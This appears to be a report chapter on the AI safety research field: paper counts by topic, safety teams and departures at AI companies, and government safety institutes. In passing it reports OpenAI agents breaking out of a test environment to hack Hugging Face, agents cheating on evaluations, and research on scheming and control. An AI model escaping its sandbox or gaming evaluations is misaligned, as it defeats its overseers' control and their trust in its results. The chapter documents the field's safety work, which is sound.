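| Topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
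|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge) | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents and goals) | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
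| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

The two counts differ considerably on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but together the two topics make up 25 per cent in both. The models evidently identified the same kind of work but divided it differently between the two topics. Such differences are a common problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used GPT-4o to categorise company papers. The researchers reviewed its choices by hand, changed some of them, and noted that the best category for a paper may not be clear.

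The mix of topics also changed. In *Whose Safety?*, the share of interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while research that attacks, constrains or tests models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences hardly changed, from six of 34 to about eight of 1,282. Because everything else grew, their share fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, and Silva and Oduro write that the topic almost disappeared. Interpretability grew from about 19 papers to more than 400 even as its share fell.

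The starting point of these trends is also uncertain. In the forum count, adversarial robustness rather than interpretability was the largest topic until 2023. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how labels made by a language model can lead researchers to find an effect that doesn't exist, miss a real one or get its direction wrong. The overall growth of safety research is too large for such errors to be a serious worry, but they could easily account for a change in the ranking of topics that starts from a few dozen papers.

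Most of the papers measure models and little else. About 94 per cent rely on automated metrics, 38 per cent analyse a model's internals, and 21 per cent design attacks. Only about 1 per cent study people, and 0.8 per cent draw on systems in use. More than a third of the abstracts don't mention any harm.

### The 28 papers on catastrophic risk

Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, 14 are about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 test for dangerous capabilities, two are about control (ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers), and one is about biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field uses to make its case to the public are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". In their discussion, they no longer limit this claim to peer-reviewed work, and treat the 28 papers as the field's output on catastrophic risk.

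The narrower claim is broadly right, though the figure of 28 is uncertain. The forum count includes 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3 per cent, from fewer conferences. Its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, probably account for some of the difference. The models probably also classified papers differently, since the forum count includes 55 dangerous-capability papers, compared with 11 in the other count.

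Each paper also has only one main topic in these figures. A study that tries to get bioweapons advice out of a chatbot might count as red-teaming, and many interpretability researchers hope their methods will one day detect deception. Adding the papers in *Whose Safety?* on monitoring, outside auditing and model organisms (models trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it) brings the total to 62, which is still under 3 per cent.

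The broader claim doesn't hold up, because much of this research never goes to a conference's main track. The ten-conference count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. It also leaves out separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place to publish a new test of dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers usually publish the results of such tests in reports that accompany their models. *Whose Safety?* cites Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) as a preprint.

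Another database, with different inclusion criteria, shows how much work lies outside the conferences. For *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, a programmer started from about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models keep those clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, most of them preprints. It underrepresents blog posts, which rarely appear in citation records, and favours work connected to the original 350.

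None of these sources breaks down preprints, company reports and forum posts by the same list of topics, so the share of all alignment work that concerns catastrophic risk is unknown. The conference figures do show that the topics most specific to alignment have barely entered the field's main peer-reviewed venues. In 2022 alignment researchers published their conceptual work mostly on a forum and their applied work mostly as papers. Conferences now publish far more of the applied work, but most research on scheming and control still does not go through conference review.

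### Who writes the papers

Most of the new papers must come from people outside the safety organisations. If the organisations' own researchers had written every paper in the ten-conference series, they would have produced about 0.25 papers each in 2022 and two each in 2025, based on the estimates of technical researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and its predecessor.

The forum count provides more direct evidence. Its compilers searched the full text of their safety papers, including affiliations and acknowledgements, for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link to at least one of these in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would hardly change the result. The specialist organisations are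 publishing more than ever, but most of the growth is happening outside them, at universities or companies.

Many of these authors may be occasional contributors. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data on safety and ethics, only 4,564, or 22 per cent, had two or more papers. That figure understates the share of regular contributors, because the field is growing fast and many people have only just published their first paper. The data also exclude ICML and NeurIPS 2025, where some of them may have published a second.

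The programmer who built the Claude database thinks that most of the newcomers' papers are not substantive and that their authors are mainly pursuing academic careers. He offers no measurements, and *Whose Safety?* reports that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew, which suggests otherwise. However, that finding depends on the label on which the models agreed least.

Some of the uncounted authors are probably in China. One critic of the headcount said it missed many Chinese groups, and ETO's tables show Chinese output on the broad definition growing 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, against 66 per cent for the United States. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among all organisations, behind Carnegie Mellon. Stanford HAI counts 322 responsible-AI papers from China and 788 from the United States in 2024, then 812 from China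 and 394 from the United States in 2025. This abrupt reversal may partly reflect changes in how affiliations are recorded, but both sources show Chinese output growing relative to American output over the long term.

### Safety and ethics as separate camps

Safety papers overtook ethics papers at the ten conferences in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. The two groups mostly publish at different conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 97 per cent appear at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences.

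Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They labelled authors by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers, left out everyone with a single paper, and linked any two people who had written together. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group, compared with about half if authors had been paired at random.

The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how cleanly the authors divide. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These percentages combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if every collaborator belongs to one of the two sides. But Roytburg and Miller's table classes 51 per cent of the authors in the network as mixed, so the calculation must either leave those authors out or assign each of them to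 a side.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps is fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so these authors connect the whole network, not just the two camps. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Direct collaboration between the camps is uncommon, but the wider network gives little support to the idea that they are isolated from each other.

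## Safety research inside AI companies

Safety research inside AI companies gained staff and influence between 2022 and 2026. Frontier developers have some of the field's largest safety teams, with access to models and computing power that few outsiders can match. But a company can reorganise or dissolve a team at any time. OpenAI broke up its best-known alignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and rearranged its other safety teams several times in 2026.

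### Models, computing power and pay

Researchers who want to study the most capable models have good reason to join the companies that train them. Staff can examine a model before its release and see how it behaves once people use it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) lists four kinds of data that companies keep to themselves: user conversation logs, safety incident reports, the data and methods used to refine a model's behaviour after its initial training, and internal test results. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public versions of the models, old collections of chat logs, and incidents reported in the press.

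Computing power is another attraction. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. This was a very different route into the field from the forum posts and small grants that Wentworth had described two years earlier.

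Companies usually pay employees partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's property, after a set period. These shares can be worth a great deal at companies whose valuations are rising quickly, and nonprofits and universities cannot offer anything similar.

Researchers also move among companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic after his doctorate and then joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies misaligned AI, and later joined OpenAI too. Such moves spread methods and contacts across the field, but the AI Security Institute and Apollo each lost an experienced researcher to a company.

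### What a company safety team does

Some of the research is not aimed at an immediate product. The Superalignment team planned to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, and how a model applies what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can check. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

Other work is part of preparing a model for release. Johannes Heidecke ran OpenAI's safety systems group from 2024 to 2026. His responsibilities included alignment training, reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic also tests its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Its responsible scaling policy sets out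 when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards, a spokesperson told City AM in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

A single job can combine several of these tasks. Korbak studied whether people can detect a model's intentions by reading its written reasoning, and investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He also helped write the company's safety strategy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

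Safety researchers at AI companies can apply their work directly to products. A university group that finds a better training method has to persuade a company to adopt it, whereas a company team may be able to use it in the next model. But company researchers also have product deadlines to meet, which leaves them less time for longer-term research.

### The rise and fall of Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast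 amounts of computing power to do the remaining alignment work.

OpenAI's Superalignment team included the company's previous alignment researchers and people from elsewhere in the company. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

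The main dispute is over whether OpenAI gave the team the computing power it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

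OpenAI's promise was vague. The company had pledged 20 per cent of the computing power "secured to date", over four years, but one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 5 per cent a year, 20 per cent every year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have dissolved the team before most of the computing power was due. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if kept in full, it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company expanded.

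Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Several said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, the computing budget of the company's main long-term alignment project depended on one executive's standing.

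OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Their reply amounts to a different view of alignment research, that studying current models is the best preparation for later ones. Many researchers outside OpenAI share that view, so the change of emphasis was not simply a retreat from safety, although management made the choice for the team.

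The losses went beyond one team. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. The estimate depends on whom he counted as safety staff.

### Mission Alignment and the reorganisations of 2026

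In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it too, moving its seven employees to other teams and making Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the changes.

OpenAI's mission alignment team was probably not a technical alignment team, despite its name. OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. A spokesperson described its closure as a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work elsewhere. Two versions of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describe the team differently. One identifies it with the group that researches how to make AI follow human intent, and quotes that group's job advertisement.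 The other, quoted by the website Ftrain, describes a team for communicating the mission, which also fits Platformer's description. The closure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's technical research, and it would be misleading to equate it with the closure of the Superalignment team.

The July 2026 changes affected far more of the technical work. Heidecke left, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. In a memo that WIRED obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn".

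The merger is defensible because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems earlier, and Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment. But the same executive now answers for both research progress and safety, so a conflict between the two may never reach anyone above her. Whether that happens depends on how OpenAI makes its release decisions.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, shows that much of the disagreement is about what counts as a team. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks,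 and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, though if OpenAI's account is right, Jain has one.

Departures continued throughout these changes. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left. A discipline can keep going despite turnover when it has written methods and senior people to teach them. Losing several leaders in one summer makes this harder, even if most junior researchers stay.

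### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, saying an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

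Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said elsewhere that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies still taking shape during it. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and he said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had once had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said IT staff had failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

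The researchers don't deny that they handled sensitive material, but they say they followed the rules as they understood them. OpenAI says the rules were clear. Without seeing the policies or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell who is right.

The dispute matters to the field because outside checks of company research depend on employees who explain systems and share documents. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to do this. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The request is reasonable whichever side is right about the dismissals, since a clear rule would protect both confidential information and researchers. The fear is harder to confirm because the evidence comes from the people OpenAI dismissed.

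### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more safety-minded of the two. Its safety work includes an interpretability team and a safeguards research group. Staff counts can't show how fast this work has grown since 2022, because Larsen and Lifland's 2022 figure includes all technical staff at what was then a small company, while McAleese's 2025 figure includes only safety researchers, at a time when the company was much larger.

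The head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted him as writing that he had seen within the organisation how "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same in himself and in society at large. This is testimony that such pressure exists, but it doesn't identify a decision in which other priorities overrode safety.

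Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was far more public. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His resignation is therefore evidence about attitudes among people who build the models, but only weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its safety teams. Anthropic replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks.

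The same two sources suggest that Google DeepMind's alignment staff grew slowly to moderately between 2022 and 2025, though the uncertainty in each count is about as large as the difference between the two counts. Over the same period, DeepMind changed from a research laboratory into the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, which brought its safety researchers closer to a commercial product.

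### Counts of company safety staff

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies spent far too little on safety, based on what she called a "rough estimate" of their staffing. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

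Mentat points out that the column doesn't disclose its method or define a safety role. A count that includes alignment research, attempts to make models misbehave, policy work and user moderation will be much larger than a count of alignment researchers alone. The summary also lists roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers belong to the same count, about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with 70 in McAleese's technical list a year earlier. Hiring could explain some of the gap, but a broader definition probably explains more.

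The percentage also depends on the denominator, which includes every kind of employee. If only a third of the 11,000 worked on building models, the safety staff would equal about 10 per cent of that group, rather than 3 per cent of all employees. Either way, safety is a small part of what the companies do. Growth will matter more than the current share. Shortly after the column, news reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year, so its safety staff would also have to nearly double to keep their share.

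### Who writes the research

Published papers allow a better comparison between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used keywords and a language model to identify the papers on safety and reliability, then divided the credit for each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

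| Author-weighted measure | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Of these, on safety and reliability | 255 (17%) | 438 (12%) |
| Citations per generative AI paper | 78 | 22 |
| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Papers on medical uses | 9 | 53 |
| Papers on accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 |

The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety, but the universities wrote more safety papers in total. The shares given above are calculated from the study's full totals. One table in the study has a row labelled "All Generative AI" that leaves out the safety papers, so dividing by that row gives shares that are too high (20 and 14 per cent).

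The comparison covers only these eleven institutions. Adding more universities, or Chinese and European ones, would reduce the companies' share of the total. Strauss and colleagues also counted research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably raises those two companies' numbers, but they left out the reports that accompany new models.

Companies have much more influence than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The true lead is larger, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. Citations partly reflect fame, since a paper about a widely used model will attract readers whatever its quality, but they also show whose methods other researchers build on or dispute.

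Company papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities write most of the work on ethics and bias. Companies wrote 30 per cent of all the generative AI papers, but 46 per cent of those on accuracy and only about 14 per cent of those on misinformation or medical uses. The paper counts are small and come from keyword searches, but they fit a commercial explanation for the focus on accuracy, since a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product.

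Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. They think the pattern leaves harms to present-day users badly neglected. Many alignment researchers would accept the description but reject the criticism, because they believe the worst risks come from the model itself. The two sides disagree about which harms matter most, and counting papers can't settle that. The count does show that a few employers now largely determine which topics are studied.

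### Dependence on employers

Some company research never becomes public. Strauss and colleagues found that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such motive, so part of the decline may come from the database used to count publications. Still, when a researcher cannot publish a finding, only the company learns from it, and other groups may spend months repeating the work.

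Shares also make staff personally dependent on their employer. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, or even mentioned that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign would also lose the shares. Several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even without enforcement, the clause could still have discouraged former staff from speaking out.

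Ordinary shares have the same effect to a lesser degree, because employees who own them lose money if a warning lowers the company's value. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his account of his own motives more credible, but doesn't necessarily improve his judgment of the risk.

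Financial interest doesn't reliably silence people, either. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* described months of conversations with dozens of employees at the leading companies, who had sounded increasingly worried. Critics answered that such warnings are hype, which raises valuations and invites regulation that would favour the largest firms. An employee's warning can therefore look brave or self-serving, and readers have few ways to tell which it is without data from outside the company.

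Employees have some power, particularly when experienced safety researchers are scarce. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term that Wang had coined. In the month Coxon resigned, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to the access employees have. This would let outsiders check some of the work that company teams now do alone. But the promise was voluntary, and within weeks the three dismissed researchers were urging OpenAI not to use their case as a reason to abandon it.

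## Government safety institutes

In 2022 no country had an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and researches their risks. By the end of 2024 about ten governments had opened one or given the job to an existing office, so the field gained a new kind of employer, with public money and some access to unreleased models. Britain's institute is the best established and was still gaining funding in late 2026. The American institute has about an eighth of the British budget, has changed its name twice, and stopped publishing its findings in 2026.

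### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, few ministers thought of language models as a safety problem, and the companies that trained the models also decided how to test them. Britain's first response to ChatGPT was mostly about industry. In April 2023 the government gave a new Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million to develop the country's capability in systems such as ChatGPT more quickly, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and gave the taskforce the lead on safety research. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the taskforce had the same kind of delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead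 UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

By September the taskforce had a new name and the narrower mission of building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most capable models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop tests for these risks, because otherwise AI companies might be "marking their own homework". Its examples of risks were a system that writes software well enough to make cyberattacks easier and one that models biology well enough to help someone make a weapon.

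Like universities and nonprofits, a government team can be neutral, but it can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited with this in mind. According to the institute, Adam Beaumont, who served as its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

### Britain's institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its priorities were testing advanced models, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information with others. It relied heavily on outside experts at first. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals among the institute's partners. ARC Evals, which later became METR,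 was a testing group within the Alignment Research Center. Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center were all on Larsen and Lifland's map of the field in 2022, when none had more than about 15 people, and about a year later they were helping the government decide how to test AI.

In February 2025 the UK's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute described this as a "clearer, more focused remit". Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems lost a possible public employer, but the institute still supported alignment researchers, launching a large alignment fund that summer.

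| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| Money | £100 million to start | About $80 million a year, with an additional £120 million announced in October |
| Researchers | A small team that had tripled in capacity by October | More than 100 technical staff |
| Research areas | Biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, across 11 partner organisations | Teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, human influence, alignment, and red-teaming |

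The 2023 details come from Hogarth (2023), who also reported that his researchers had a combined 150 years of experience with frontier AI. The 2026 teams come from the AI Security Institute's job board, which lists cyber and chemical-biological work under "risks" and alignment and red-teaming under "solutions". The institute is best known for testing, but it does more than measure dangers. DSIT, the science department that houses it, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and calls it the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research. The department is assessing its own institute, but no other government has reported a comparable programme.

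More than 100 technical staff is at least twice the 50 full-time equivalents that McAleese listed for the institute in 2025. He was guessing from public information, and some of the technical staff may be engineers he would not have counted. If all of them belong in his total, the number of technical researchers at safety organisations rises by about 8 per cent. It is less clear whether the team is still growing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also gave the number of technical experts as "over a hundred" in his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, but that could still be true if the team had grown or shrunk considerably.

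The British budget figure is also indirect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year and says this is about an eighth of the British budget, which would therefore be about $80 million, or roughly £60 million. The additional £120 million that the Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) would cover about two years of spending at that rate. The annual increase depends on how long the money has to last.

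Hiring is harder, since the institute pays less than AI companies do. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri still credit it with bringing top technical people into government in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It can't always keep them. Jasmine Wang, for example, returned to OpenAI in 2025. The institute's leadership also changed in 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and took a second post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, when the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), it had two directors instead of an interim one.

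### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Under a voluntary arrangement, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow government guidelines on testing and transparency.

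In June 2025, President Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to be "industry’s primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article by MacKenzie from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes the view that the institute's core mission had survived the change.

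NIST's AI centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. But its current mandate, set out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign systems for back doors and hostile influence, compare American AI with that of rivals, and oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

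A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about competition with China, two were about security, and none was about alignment. Some of the centre's work is still useful to alignment researchers, such as its research blog's coverage of AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

In 2026 the centre took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the wording to that department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles. Only the vocabulary seems to have changed, because the centre's main purpose is still to be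 industry's point of contact for testing and research.

Leadership turnover in 2026 did more damage. The centre's director lost his job in April, within days of getting it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

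The centre had also stopped publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. He noted that the reports came soon after an executive order of 2 June, which gave instructions on AI to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, among others. The letter shows that at least one senator was asking about the halt in June, although ABC News dates Congress's questions to August. The halt was recent at the time, since the centre released an assessment of a Chinese model that had come out on 16 June.

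Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. For other researchers, the end of publication is the more serious loss, because they can't check unpublished results or build on them. Some joint work still appears. In October the company Scale AI released a test, produced with the centre, of how much models know about dangerous chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

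Few people defend the centre's budget as adequate. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million rather than $10 million, and considers it too small for the duties that Trump's AI plan assigned to the centre. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Ten million dollars would pay only about 20 people at the top salary METR was offering in 2026.

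### Other institutes and the international network

Elsewhere, governments mostly added the work to bodies they already had. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea gave it to a state institute for electronics and telecommunications research. Canada founded its institute in November 2024 within its industry ministry, with CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. That is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's allocation, although Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States.

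The European Union's AI Office, founded in May 2024, is part of the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it can demand information that most safety institutes have to request.

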